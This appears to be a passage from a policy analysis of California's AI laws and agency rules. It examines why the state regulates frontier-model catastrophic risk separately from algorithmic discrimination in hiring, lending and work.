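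The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages. Unions can waive the whole law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

### The model maker, the vendor and the employer

In the hiring example, the bills reach the three companies as follows.

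| Bill | AI company | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 331 (died 2024) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AB 2930, July 2024 version (died 2024) | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | No | No | Yes, a notice to applicants |
| AB 1018, August 2026 version (died 2026) | Only if it intends or advertises the model for such decisions | Yes | Yes, with the résumé exception |
| SB 947 (law; operative July 2027) | No | No | No, because it does not cover hiring |

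So none of these bills, including the one that became law, will protect the older applicants in the example. They have to rely on general discrimination law and the two agencies' rules. If the vendor's product instead recommended which employees to fire, SB 947 would apply to the employer. The AI company would have duties under the bill only towards its own staff.

AB 331 counted a system as an automated decision tool only if it was "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to" make consequential decisions or be a controlling factor in them. A vendor's hiring product meets that test, but a general-purpose model doesn't, so the bill excluded the AI company that developed the model.

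AB 2930 is the difficult case. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill had a similar limit, but by July the limit was gone. The bill then defined an automated decision tool as any AI system or service that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it could alter the outcome. The frontier model in the example is an AI system whose scores decide who gets rejected. A "developer" was anyone who "designs, codes, or produces" such a tool, which, read literally, includes the AI company. Courts also tend to assume that a legislature intends to change a bill's meaning when it deletes a limit.

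There is a good argument for the opposite reading. The second half of the definition of developer covered anyone who substantially modified an AI system "for the intended purpose" of making consequential decisions. That wording distinguishes an AI system from a decision tool, and suggests that a general-purpose system becomes a tool only when someone adapts it. Developers also had to describe their tool's intended uses, which is awkward for a company whose customers use its model for almost everything. A court could reasonably have adopted either reading.

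If the AI company counted as a developer, it had to assess its model for discrimination and mitigate any reasonable risk it found before offering the model to potential deployers. A finding of bias in hiring could therefore have delayed the commercial release of a frontier model. The companies that SB 1047 covered could have faced a second rule of the same type, in a bill that neither mentioned SB 1047 nor coordinated with it.

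AB 1018, SB 7 and SB 947 use the term "automated decision system" (ADS), which covers only software that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". General-purpose models write essays and computer code, but they will also produce a score when given a résumé and asked for one. AB 1018's definition covered systems "designed or used" to assist or replace human judgment, so a vendor's use of a model to score résumés could have been enough to make the model an ADS. It is less clear whether the term covers a product that asks the model for a one-page summary of each applicant. A summary is simpler than the application, and a slanted one could lead an employer to reject a good candidate, but it isn't much like a score or a classification. The phrase "simplified output" therefore doesn't reliably exclude the AI company, and it may fail to cover some products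 that influence decisions.

The definition fits awkwardly because the bills adapt it from an existing statute, which ordered an inventory of the high-risk systems that state agencies were using or considering. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the statute's definition, which is almost the same. The exclusions for spam filters and calculators also come from that statute. SB 7 and SB 947 repeat the definition nearly word for word, and AB 1018 makes only small changes. This is fairly good evidence of institutional habit, since drafters starting afresh in 2025 would have had good reason to consider general-purpose models.

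AB 1018's duties applied only to a "covered ADS", one that a deployer uses to profile a person for a consequential decision. The last version of the bill excluded any generative AI system "not intended or advertised" for that purpose. The definition in the committee's summary of the July 2025 version lacks this exclusion. Under the final wording, the AI company in the example would have had no duties unless it intended or advertised its model for screening people. Even if it had counted as a developer, it would have owed instructions only to potential deployers and only for uses that it approved. The vendor would have had to work out for itself whether the model was biased.

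The exclusion also affected employers. Suppose the employer in the example skipped the vendor and pasted résumés into an ordinary chatbot. The wording leaves open whether "intended" refers to the AI company's intention or the employer's. If the employer's intention counts, the employer would have had to give applicants notice, an explanation and an appeal. If the AI company's intention counts, the chatbot is not a covered ADS, and the employer would have had none of these duties. That second reading would have rewarded employers for using a tool not designed for hiring, which is very unlikely to have been the aim.

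This exclusion is the clearest sign in any of the five bills that someone made a deliberate choice about general-purpose models. One principled reason for it is that an AI company can't foresee every use of its model, while a vendor knows exactly what its product is for. It would also have been a natural concession to AI companies that opposed the bill. Bauer-Kahan's bills excluded general-purpose models in 2023 (AB 331), arguably included them by July 2024 (AB 2930), and excluded them again by August 2026 (AB 1018). The July 2024 version makes it less likely that she was working from a fixed view that model makers should answer only for catastrophes.

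The later bills coordinate with other laws. SB 7, AB 1018 and SB 947 all preserve the CPPA's rules for businesses under the state privacy law. AB 1018 would also have let lenders rely on notices that federal credit law already requires, if those covered the same information, and let schools use their existing procedures for student records. None of the three bills refers to SB 1047 or SB 53. Their drafters mostly wanted to spare employers, lenders and schools from duplicate paperwork, and SB 53 doesn't require any paperwork from those organizations.

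## How the privacy and civil rights agencies wrote their rules

California agencies must publish the rules they propose and explain in writing why they changed them, so an agency's rulemaking file is better evidence of motive than the text of a bill. From September 2023 until the spring of 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA) drafts would have put duties on companies that train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agency's board then dropped most of those duties.

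### The 2020 mandate

Proposition 24 required the privacy agency to issue "regulations governing access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) (quoted in National Law Review, 2023). A business that receives an access request must give meaningful information about the logic of the decision and describe its likely outcome. The agency also had to require risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. Their stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits.

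This mandate is why a privacy agency was writing rules on hiring and lending software. The agency asked for preliminary public comments in February 2023, according to the timeline in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. That was a year before SB 1047.

The mandate, however, left the agency to decide which technology and which decisions the rules would cover. Because training a model on people's personal information is a use of that information, the agency could plausibly have covered a good deal of model training, and at first it proposed to do so.

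### The drafts of 2023 and 2024

The California Privacy Protection Agency's first version, *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), was the broadest. Staff prepared it for a board meeting that September. It would have required businesses to complete a risk assessment before using personal information to train any AI or automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), and its definition of AI named large language models as an example. Businesses would have had to consider discrimination, lost economic opportunities and effects on free speech, among other harms. They could not have gone ahead if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits.

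A business that supplied its AI to others also had to explain what uses were appropriate. If a business customer's own use required a risk assessment, as hiring did, the supplier had to provide all the facts needed for that assessment. In the hiring example, if the AI company had trained its model on consumers' personal information, it would have had to consider discrimination itself and then help the vendor do the same. Of the five automated-decision bills, only AB 2930 came close to requiring this, and only on one reading of its definitions.

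The California Privacy Protection Agency's December draft, *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), limited the training duty to systems that could be used for certain listed purposes. These included operating generative models "such as large language models", so frontier model companies were still covered. But staff marked the whole provision as a question for the board. The first draft of the separate ADMT rules, released in November, also included training only as an option for discussion, according to Data Protection Report's *California proposes rules for automated decision making* (2023).

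The board was divided. In March 2024 it voted only 3–2 for further edits to the revised drafts and did not yet begin formal rulemaking, as National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024) reports. The agency held three public sessions that May and published its formal proposal on November 22, 2024. The main changes between the first draft and the final rules were these:

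| Version | Training on personal information that triggers duties | Behavioral advertising | Software that counts as ADMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 draft | Any AI or ADMT | Covered only through the sale or sharing of personal information | Makes decisions or helps humans make them |
| December 2023 draft | AI or ADMT for listed uses, including large language models | Risk assessment | Makes decisions or helps humans make them |
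| November 2024 proposal | AI or ADMT for listed uses, including generative models | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | Replaces human decisions or substantially facilitates them |
| Final rules, 2025 | Only technology that the business intends for certain uses; no mention of AI or generative models | Covered only through the sale or sharing of personal information | Replaces human decisions, with no real human involvement |

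Behavioral advertising means choosing ads for people based on their past activity. It has little to do with frontier models, but it mattered a great deal to the companies that lobbied the agency.

### The agency's view of AB 2930

In July 2024, after the California Privacy Protection Agency had drafted its rules but before it formally proposed them, its staff wrote the board a memo about AB 2930. The bill and the draft rules both required assessments, notice and some right to opt out, so many businesses would have faced two sets of requirements. Staff warned that this would confuse businesses and that later amendments to the bill could make the conflict worse.

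Agency staff recommended that the board support AB 2930 only if the Legislature amended it. The amendments would give the agency the power to enforce the bill and the option to write rules under parts of it. They would also allow an assessment done under another law to count under AB 2930 if it met the same requirements. Staff had already suggested these changes to Bauer-Kahan, who replied that she needed more time to consider them.

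Staff also objected that AB 2930's opt-out covered only fully automated decisions, and wanted it to cover decisions in which software played a substantial role. Ten months later, the agency narrowed its own rules in almost exactly the way it had criticized.

The memo notes that the draft rules covered the training of large language models. It doesn't discuss SB 1047, which was before the Legislature that same month and would have regulated some of the companies that train them. Because the memo was specifically about AB 2930, this omission is only weak evidence, but it fits the explanation from institutional habit, which is that staff looked for laws that imposed similar paperwork on the same businesses and so saw SB 1047 as outside their area.

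### The retreat of 2025

The strongest objections came after the CPPA formally proposed its rules. Eighteen legislators objected in the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter to the agency signed on February 19, 2025. They argued that the CPPA had no authority to regulate AI, because Proposition 24 does not mention AI and the Legislature had never granted that authority. They told the agency to redraft all of its rules to reduce their cost. Bauer-Kahan, McNerney and Wiener did not sign the letter.

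This letter is among the best evidence on whether California separated the two subjects on principle. The signers listed frontier model safety, discrimination, labor and privacy together as parts of the AI policy the Legislature had debated in 2024. They also quoted Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, as a reason for caution about rules on automated decisions. They treated AI as a single field and objected to an agency regulating it. If the Legislature had followed their reasoning consistently, it would have handled both subjects itself, and perhaps together.

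Business groups made a similar argument about authority. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, called the requirements "untethered from the agency's limited privacy mandate" and noted that the Legislature and governor were still considering how to regulate AI. In EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), a coalition of privacy groups, unions and others replied that many of the groups asking the agency to defer to the Legislature were also opposing the bills there. This is a fair point about those groups' sincerity, but it doesn't settle whether they were right about the law. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, argued instead that AI rules are part of privacy law because they govern how others use information about people.

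The debate about cost was somewhat misleading because the figures the legislators cited, $3.5 billion in first-year costs and 98,000 initial job losses, covered the whole package, including annual cybersecurity audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) puts the direct cost of the final package at $4.8 billion over ten years, down from $9.7 billion. The audits account for 71 percent of that, risk assessments for 13 percent and the ADMT rules for 9 percent. Some of the reduction came from correcting an assumption about the audits rather than weakening the rules. The agency's estimate of benefits, $282 billion over ten years, counts only avoided losses from cybercrime, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the AI provisions were worth having.

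On April 4, 2025, the California privacy agency's board narrowed key definitions and removed requirements on targeted advertising and AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). At that meeting, board member Alastair Mactaggart warned that if the agency passed the rules, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". The coalition had criticized the January removal of Vinhcent Le, one of the board's strongest supporters of consumer and worker protections.

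Fisher Phillips' *Newsom vs. Privacy Watchdog* (2025) dates Newsom's letter to April 23. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes him as writing that the rules could have "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs", and that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". The letter came after the April decision to drop the training requirements, so it can't have caused that decision. But Newsom also wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff for a year, so he may well have influenced it.

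The board voted unanimously for the weaker rules in early May. CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reports that business groups, lawmakers and the governor had pressured the agency. The agency published the changes on May 9, took comments until June 2 and made no further substantive changes. All five board members approved the package on July 24, and the Office of Administrative Law approved it on September 22.

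CalChamber complained that the board had seemingly ignored the governor's and legislators' suggestions, while Consumer Watchdog accused the agency of giving in to large companies in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*. Consumer Watchdog described the direction of the changes more accurately, since the board made most of the AI changes requested in the letters.

### The final rules

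The ADMT rules apply to businesses covered by the state privacy law. In 2024 the law covered businesses that had $25 million in annual revenue, handled the personal information of 100,000 consumers, or made at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The agency expects the ADMT rules to apply to about 5,200 firms, a tenth of the businesses it estimates the law covers. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules.

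The rules cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Decisions about pay also count. In 2025 the board removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list, and specified that advertising is not a significant decision.

A tool falls outside the CPPA's ADMT rules if a human who knows how to interpret its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to make or change the decision. This standard is stricter than the human check in SB 947, which a manager can satisfy by looking at the same data the software used. SB 947 requires its review, while a review that meets the CPPA's standard exempts the business from the ADMT duties.

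A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give notice when or before it collects the personal information it plans to use. If it already has the information, it must give notice before using it for this purpose. The notice must explain how the technology reaches a decision and how the business will decide about people who opt out. Afterward, a person can ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the result. The business doesn't have to disclose trade secrets. The board dropped an earlier requirement to notify people of adverse decisions.

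The right to opt out has large exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Under certain conditions, it also doesn't have to offer one for hiring, school admissions, or allocating work or pay, as long as the technology works for the business's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The 2024 proposal would have required the business to evaluate the technology and adopt safeguards to ensure that it met both requirements. An employer that has never tested its software for bias can now use the exception, but would lose it if the software turned out to discriminate.

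Risk assessments have a wider scope than the other ADMT duties. A business must also do one if it sells personal information, for example, or uses software to draw conclusions about workers from systematic observation. Businesses have until December 31, 2027 to assess activities already under way when the rules took effect, and until April 1, 2028 to send the agency basic information about their assessments. They have to provide full reports only on request. The first draft of the rules would have banned processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The final rules instead repeat the statute's language, which makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the goal of an assessment.

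### The Civil Rights Council's employment rules

The Civil Rights Council had an easier task because it only had to amend its existing employment regulations. The amendments, which took effect on October 1, 2025, explain how those regulations apply when an employer uses an automated-decision system (ADS).

The Council's rules apply ordinary discrimination law to software, but don't give workers a general right to notice or to opt out. If an employer may not reject applicants because of their age, it may not use an ADS to do so. The rules also cover unintentional discrimination. If a seemingly neutral test screens out one protected group much more often than others, the employer generally needs a good job-related justification for it. Whether the employer tested the system for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results can be relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Employers must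 also keep related records for four years.

The rules can cover some vendors. A company that carries out a function employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants, can count as the employer's agent even if it uses software to do the work. An AI company that only sells access to a general-purpose model probably isn't an agent under these rules, so they usually don't cover the company that trained the model.

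The Council's definition of an ADS includes software that "facilitates" human decisions about employment. The CPPA removed similar wording from its own definition in 2025. In the hiring example, if a qualified recruiter reviews every score and can overrule it, the employer avoids the CPPA's ADMT duties but is still liable for discrimination under the Council's rules.

The two agencies coordinated to some extent. In its statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) says it revised the wording of an exclusion for certain technologies to match the Council's employment rules. It also aligned its definition of housing with the Council's housing regulations. Neither agency could have matched its rules to SB 53 as enacted, because Newsom signed it a week after the CPPA's rules received final approval.

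### The broken link to model developers

When the board dropped the AI-training duties, it removed the clearest link between the automated-decision measures and the companies that make frontier models, though some weaker links remain. A business must still do a risk assessment if it uses personal information to train technology that it intends for certain uses, such as facial recognition or ADMT for significant decisions. Various actions can show that intent, so a frontier developer might have to do an assessment if it actively promoted its model for screening tenants. A business that trains ADMT on personal information and supplies it to another business for significant decisions must also give that customer any facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment.

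In 2024 the Legislature passed a separate statute, AB 1008, that affects AI models themselves. TechFreedom's *California should narrow proposed definition of automated decision making technology* describes it as the privacy act's first mention of AI. Under AB 1008, personal information can exist in the form of an AI system that can output it. Consumers' privacy rights may therefore apply to information stored in a model, whatever use the developer intended.

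In their early drafts, California officials seriously considered making model developers responsible for more than catastrophes. If SB 1047 had also become law, the same company would have had to examine both its model's catastrophic risks and the model's possible contribution to discrimination. The two subjects would still have been separate, because a developer could have completed a privacy assessment without considering catastrophic risk. The draft duties also would not have covered some training data, because the privacy act generally doesn't treat publicly available information as personal information.

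The agency's official reasons for removing AI, deepfakes and generative models from the training provision are thin. In its statement of reasons, it writes that the change will "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", that the new intent standard addresses some of the highest-risk training uses, and that commenters had asked for such a standard. Focusing on the highest risks is a partial rationale, but the agency doesn't explain why training a general-purpose model poses less risk to privacy than training a facial-recognition system. Its cost estimates don't give a separate figure for this change.

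The agency had better arguments for this cut than the ones it gave. It could have said that a deployer knows how it will use a model while the developer often doesn't, or that the Legislature was already dealing with frontier developers. It also did not accept its critics' claim that AI was outside its authority. It explained that it deleted the definition of AI because the rules no longer used the term, and that the rules may still apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not".

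Political pressure is the most likely explanation for the cut, given the letters, the threat of lawsuits and the timing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agency has little incentive to admit in an official document that it gave in, and some board members may have thought the earlier drafts went too far. In comments that the California Privacy Protection Agency published, the software trade group BSA welcomed the shift in focus to ADMT "rather than broader AI tools". But the agency's opponents mainly wanted a weaker regulator and rules that cost less to comply with. Their letters contain no sign that they cared whether California dealt with discrimination and catastrophic risk in the same law.

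## The reasons lawmakers and their advisers gave

Lawmakers and their advisers often explained why they wanted to regulate AI, but seldom why they dealt with catastrophe and discrimination in separate bills. They gave most of the reasons relevant to the separation after SB 1047 had made frontier safety its own subject, so those reasons are weak evidence of what caused the separation.

In a June 2026 analysis of SB 947, staff of the Assembly privacy committee write that the five principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* inform the state's efforts to regulate automated decision systems, including SB 947 and AB 1018. The White House published the Blueprint in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Legislature passed a resolution adopting it in 2023. Under its principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect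 people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a human alternative.

The Blueprint treated safety and discrimination together. Its safety principle called for testing systems before deployment and sometimes not deploying them, which is roughly what SB 1047 later required for frontier models. But the committee staff note that the Blueprint is about automated decision systems, despite the "AI" in its title. The Blueprint helps explain why California has automated-decision bills, but not why the frontier bills left out discrimination.

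### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four weeks after AB 2930 died. His reasons for the veto could have shaped SB 53, but they can't explain why the Legislature had considered two bills instead of one.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in national security risks. He objected mainly to the bill's use of training cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

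In the passage most relevant to the separation, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. His three criteria come close to describing AB 2930 and the privacy agency's draft rules, which covered important decisions and personal information regardless of a model's size. On a literal reading, he was asking for a frontier law based on the same criteria as the automated-decision measures.

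It is unclear whether Newsom thought SB 1047 covered too little or too much. He may have wanted it to cover a small model that handles medical records, or to exempt a large model that only drafts emails. *A delicate balance*, a page by the law firm Linklaters, emphasizes the burden on lower-risk deployments, and Newsom's remark about basic functions supports that reading. His worry about small models suggests instead that he thought the bill covered too little. "Critical decision-making" might not refer to hiring or lending. His veto message is mostly about catastrophic harm, so he could have meant software that helps run a power grid.

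None of these readings suggests that he wanted separate laws for catastrophe and discrimination. He mentioned neither discrimination nor AB 2930, and when he listed the risks that other 2024 bills addressed, he put online privacy, critical infrastructure and workforce disruption in the same sentence. He did praise the dozen or more bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks", which suggests he preferred narrow laws to a comprehensive one. That preference would lead to many separate laws, but it wouldn't determine where the main division between them falls.

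Veto messages also serve political purposes. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi was willing to believe that lobbying and political calculation explained the veto, but not that Newsom really found the bill insufficiently comprehensive. People outside the governor's office can't determine his motives from the message alone. His later decisions are better evidence, because if he cared a lot about how people use AI, he should have wanted a successor bill that took use into account.

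### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, and other experts, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached its final form.

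The group focused on frontier models because that was how it understood Newsom's request, although it described him as asking more broadly for help with the deployment, use and governance of generative AI. It set aside AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centers and many forms of misuse, and took no position on any bill. Its narrow scope was therefore not a finding about which risks belong in the same law.

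Discrimination and privacy do appear among the risks it describes. The group borrowed its classification from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio:

- **Malicious use** includes scams, cyberattacks and biological attacks.
- **Malfunctions** include both bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks**, which come from widespread use, include privacy violations and disruption of the labor market.

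This scheme puts bias in the same category as loss of control, while California's bills put them in different statutes.

The evidence was also stronger for the harms that SB 53 leaves out. Following Bengio's report, Bommasani and colleagues describe clear and established evidence of harm from bias and privacy violations, but growing and still unclear evidence about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They argue, however, that policymakers should also act on sound predictions, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. They also report that evidence about catastrophic risk had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

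On which developers to regulate, the group partly agreed with Newsom's objection to SB 1047. It advised against relying on training compute alone and suggested that compute works best as an easy first filter. It also saw promise in thresholds based on a model's effects, such as whether companies or agencies have built it into high-stakes systems for hiring or awarding benefits. These thresholds are hard to apply in practice because developers may not know how people use their models, especially if anyone can download them. The advisers connected frontier models with decisions about individuals, and lawmakers had this advice when they finished SB 53.

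The group had published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and the final report lists their comments under topics outside its scope. The group did not argue there, or in any of the eight principles in the report's summary, that such rules belong in other laws. It seems to have assumed from the start that frontier AI would have a separate policy.

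One of those principles is that early policy choices can persist and shape later ones. For example, SB 1047 never became law but still determined what the governor's advisers studied.

### The reasons for SB 53's scope

The closest thing to an official argument for SB 53's scope is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. In his statement there, Wiener lists what the bill does and says that safety does not stifle success, but he doesn't explain why the bill covers only catastrophic risk.

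Li's group had recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The staff write that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide that person through making one. In their view, each type of conduct on SB 53's list used to require expert-level knowledge.

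Marginal risk could justify leaving discrimination out if frontier models only repeat an old problem. Biased hiring software is older than these models. The Assembly privacy committee recounts that in 2015 Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system because it excluded women, having learned from ten years of mostly male résumés. But frontier models could easily make discrimination worse. They let almost any employer screen applicants cheaply, and if thousands of employers use the same model, they may all reject the same people. The staff made a similar point when they warned that biases in a few widely used models could cause systemic failures in health care and finance.

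But the staff did not apply the marginal-risk test to bias or privacy. They listed both among the risks that had already had real-world impacts and described loss of control as less established, then explained a definition that covers loss of control and leaves out bias. They were also defending a choice that Wiener had already made, since SB 1047 had concentrated on catastrophe the year before Li's group recommended thinking about marginal risk.

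Lawmakers knew what they were omitting. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1018, chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53, and the same committee later reviewed SB 947. Its analyses of the two bills introduce AI in almost the same words. Both distinguish predictive AI, trained on small, specific datasets to make recommendations and predictions, from generative AI, trained on massive datasets to produce text and images. The SB 947 analysis adds that ADS typically use predictive AI. This would be a fairly good technical basis for separate laws if it were always true, but an employer can also use a generative model to score a résumé.

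The staff attributed a long list of amendments to opponents' concerns, including ones that removed outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. None of those amendments concerned discrimination or privacy. By this account, bargaining weakened SB 53 but wasn't the reason California regulates frontier AI safety separately from those issues.

The staff also quoted Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data, but their explanation of the bill's scope never returns to it. SB 53 answered some of his objections much better than others:

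| Newsom's objection to SB 1047 | SB 53's response |
|---|---|
| It ignored high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | None; coverage still doesn't depend on how people use a model |
| It applied strict standards to basic functions | Much lighter duties, which still apply whatever the model does |
| It missed small but dangerous models | None; a new revenue test also spares smaller companies most duties |
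| It might not keep pace with the technology | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 let an agency change the computing thresholds itself |
| It lacked an empirical basis | An expert report came first, and companies must disclose more about risks |

CalChamber and two other business groups pointed out the gap in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Li's group had used to show that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. The business groups had opposed much of the bill for other reasons, but they were right that the revenue test widened the gap.

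Newsom signed SB 53 anyway. He may have changed his mind about model size after seeing the new evidence on biological weapons, although his advisers still recommended against relying on compute alone. It seems more likely that AI's use in critical decisions was never his main concern, and that he could accept a law based on model size once its duties were light enough.

### The veto of SB 7

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which McNerney had presented as an extension of labor law. In his statement in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), McNerney starts with a 2021 law that stopped employers from setting productivity demands at the expense of health and safety, then argues that "robo-bosses" still threaten workers. This supports the explanation that California regulates these subjects separately out of institutional habit, because McNerney was continuing a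 line of workplace bills in which catastrophic risk would have been out of place.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated use of ADS can harm workers. But he wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought some of its restrictions were too broad. For example, it limited the use of customer ratings, which he said can help employers reward good workers. He noted that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules partly covered discipline and dismissal, and he wanted to see how well they worked before enacting a new law.

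Newsom's vetoes of SB 1047 and SB 7 are consistent if his real concern was the burden on harmless uses, which he described as "the most basic functions" in 2024 and "the most innocuous tools" in 2025. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring critical decisions and a year later rejected SB 7, a bill about critical decisions. Opponents of SB 7 had also complained about the burden on harmless uses. Less than three weeks before the veto, state senator Choi objected in *SB 7 Veto Request* (2025) that the bill regulated even low-risk applications. A dislike of broad burdens can explain both vetoes, but it applies to any AI bill and gives no reason to regulate catastrophic risks separately from discrimination.

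Newsom's wish to wait for the privacy agency's rules is harder to accept as a main reason. He pressed the agency to narrow those rules in April 2025. He then signed SB 947 in September 2026, three months before businesses had to comply with the ADMT rules, so there was still very little to assess. The staff who analyzed SB 947 seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. They left out the paragraph about the agency when they quoted the SB 7 veto. They also explained how the new bill addressed Newsom's other complaints by dropping the notice before use and the limit on customer ratings.

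### Whether separate laws make sense

Lawmakers may have had good reasons they never wrote down. The most obvious is that the two groups of measures regulate different companies. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Task-specific AI predicts a particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Lending, hiring and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them all. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories or computer code, where the dangers are different. Often its uses share only the model's technical properties, such as size and training compute, which are poor proxies for harm.

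Testing also differs. Developers can check a task-specific system against past cases with known outcomes that they kept out of its training data. A general-purpose model has no single task to check. Evaluators often give it multiple-choice questions about its abilities or biases, but its answers may be poor evidence of how it behaves in a particular company's hiring process. A law written for one type of AI can therefore fit the other badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill that covered AI-generated content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output, a requirement that suits a credit score but makes very little sense for an essay written by a chatbot.

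This is a good argument for giving an AI company and an employer different duties, but a weaker one for the laws California wrote. The paper recommends regulating uses and effects and using technical proxies sparingly, whereas SB 53 relies on one such proxy, training compute, to identify models. The paper also notes that general-purpose AI raises the same concerns as older software when people use it for hiring, lending or housing. Catastrophic risk seems to be an exception, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever product contains it. That justifies some rules for the model itself, but it doesn't justify sparing the developer any duties about bias, such as telling a hiring vendor what its own tests found.

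Another argument is that the law should prevent rare disasters but remedy individual wrongs after they happen. A court can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant, but no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. However, California's measures follow this distinction only loosely. AB 2930 also relied on prevention, and SB 53 doesn't itself forbid releasing a dangerous model. Remedies also work poorly for people who never learn that software rejected them.

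New rules may be less necessary for discrimination than for catastrophe because discrimination law already covers harms such as biased hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues observe that addressing harms from AI does not always require AI-specific authority. But murder and theft are also already illegal, including when someone uses an AI model to commit them. Punishment after a catastrophe comes too late, so this argument depends heavily on the one about prevention. It also supports passing fewer new laws about discrimination rather than regulating discrimination and catastrophe separately.

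Agencies also have different expertise. The Office of Emergency Services knows about disasters and the Civil Rights Department knows about discrimination, and neither could easily do the other's job. But one statute can assign work to several agencies, and the Attorney General would have enforced both SB 53 and AB 1018. The European Union included distinct duties for makers of general-purpose models in a broader AI statute. All four arguments support different duties for different dangers, but they don't establish whether those duties should be in one law or several.

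The main argument against separation is that one model can cause both types of harm. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities could publish what it knows about bias in the same report. This would help vendors building hiring products, who are much less able to investigate the model themselves, but SB 53 doesn't require it. Still, separate laws work well enough for harms with a common source, as long as each law exists. Governments regulate car crashes and car pollution under different laws without obvious trouble.

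Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, cite a critique that regulating technology by its risks may obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify and leave out those that marginalized groups experience. SB 53 is open to that criticism because it is built around measurable disasters, with thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. A strong second law on automated decisions would largely answer the criticism, but such bills have often failed to become law in California, including AB 2930 and AB 1018.

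Separate bills also let opponents defeat the politically weaker one while the other passes. Fisher Phillips notes that Newsom signed the frontier law only weeks before he vetoed SB 7. A California governor can strike individual spending items but otherwise has to accept or reject a bill whole, so a combined bill would have forced him to take both or neither, and he might well have chosen neither. He had already vetoed SB 1047, which dealt only with catastrophe, and a combined bill would probably have added employers, landlords and lenders to its opponents. Supporters of frontier safety therefore had a practical reason to keep discrimination out of their bill, even if they saw no reason in principle. Supporters of the automated-decision bills had more to gain from joining the two.

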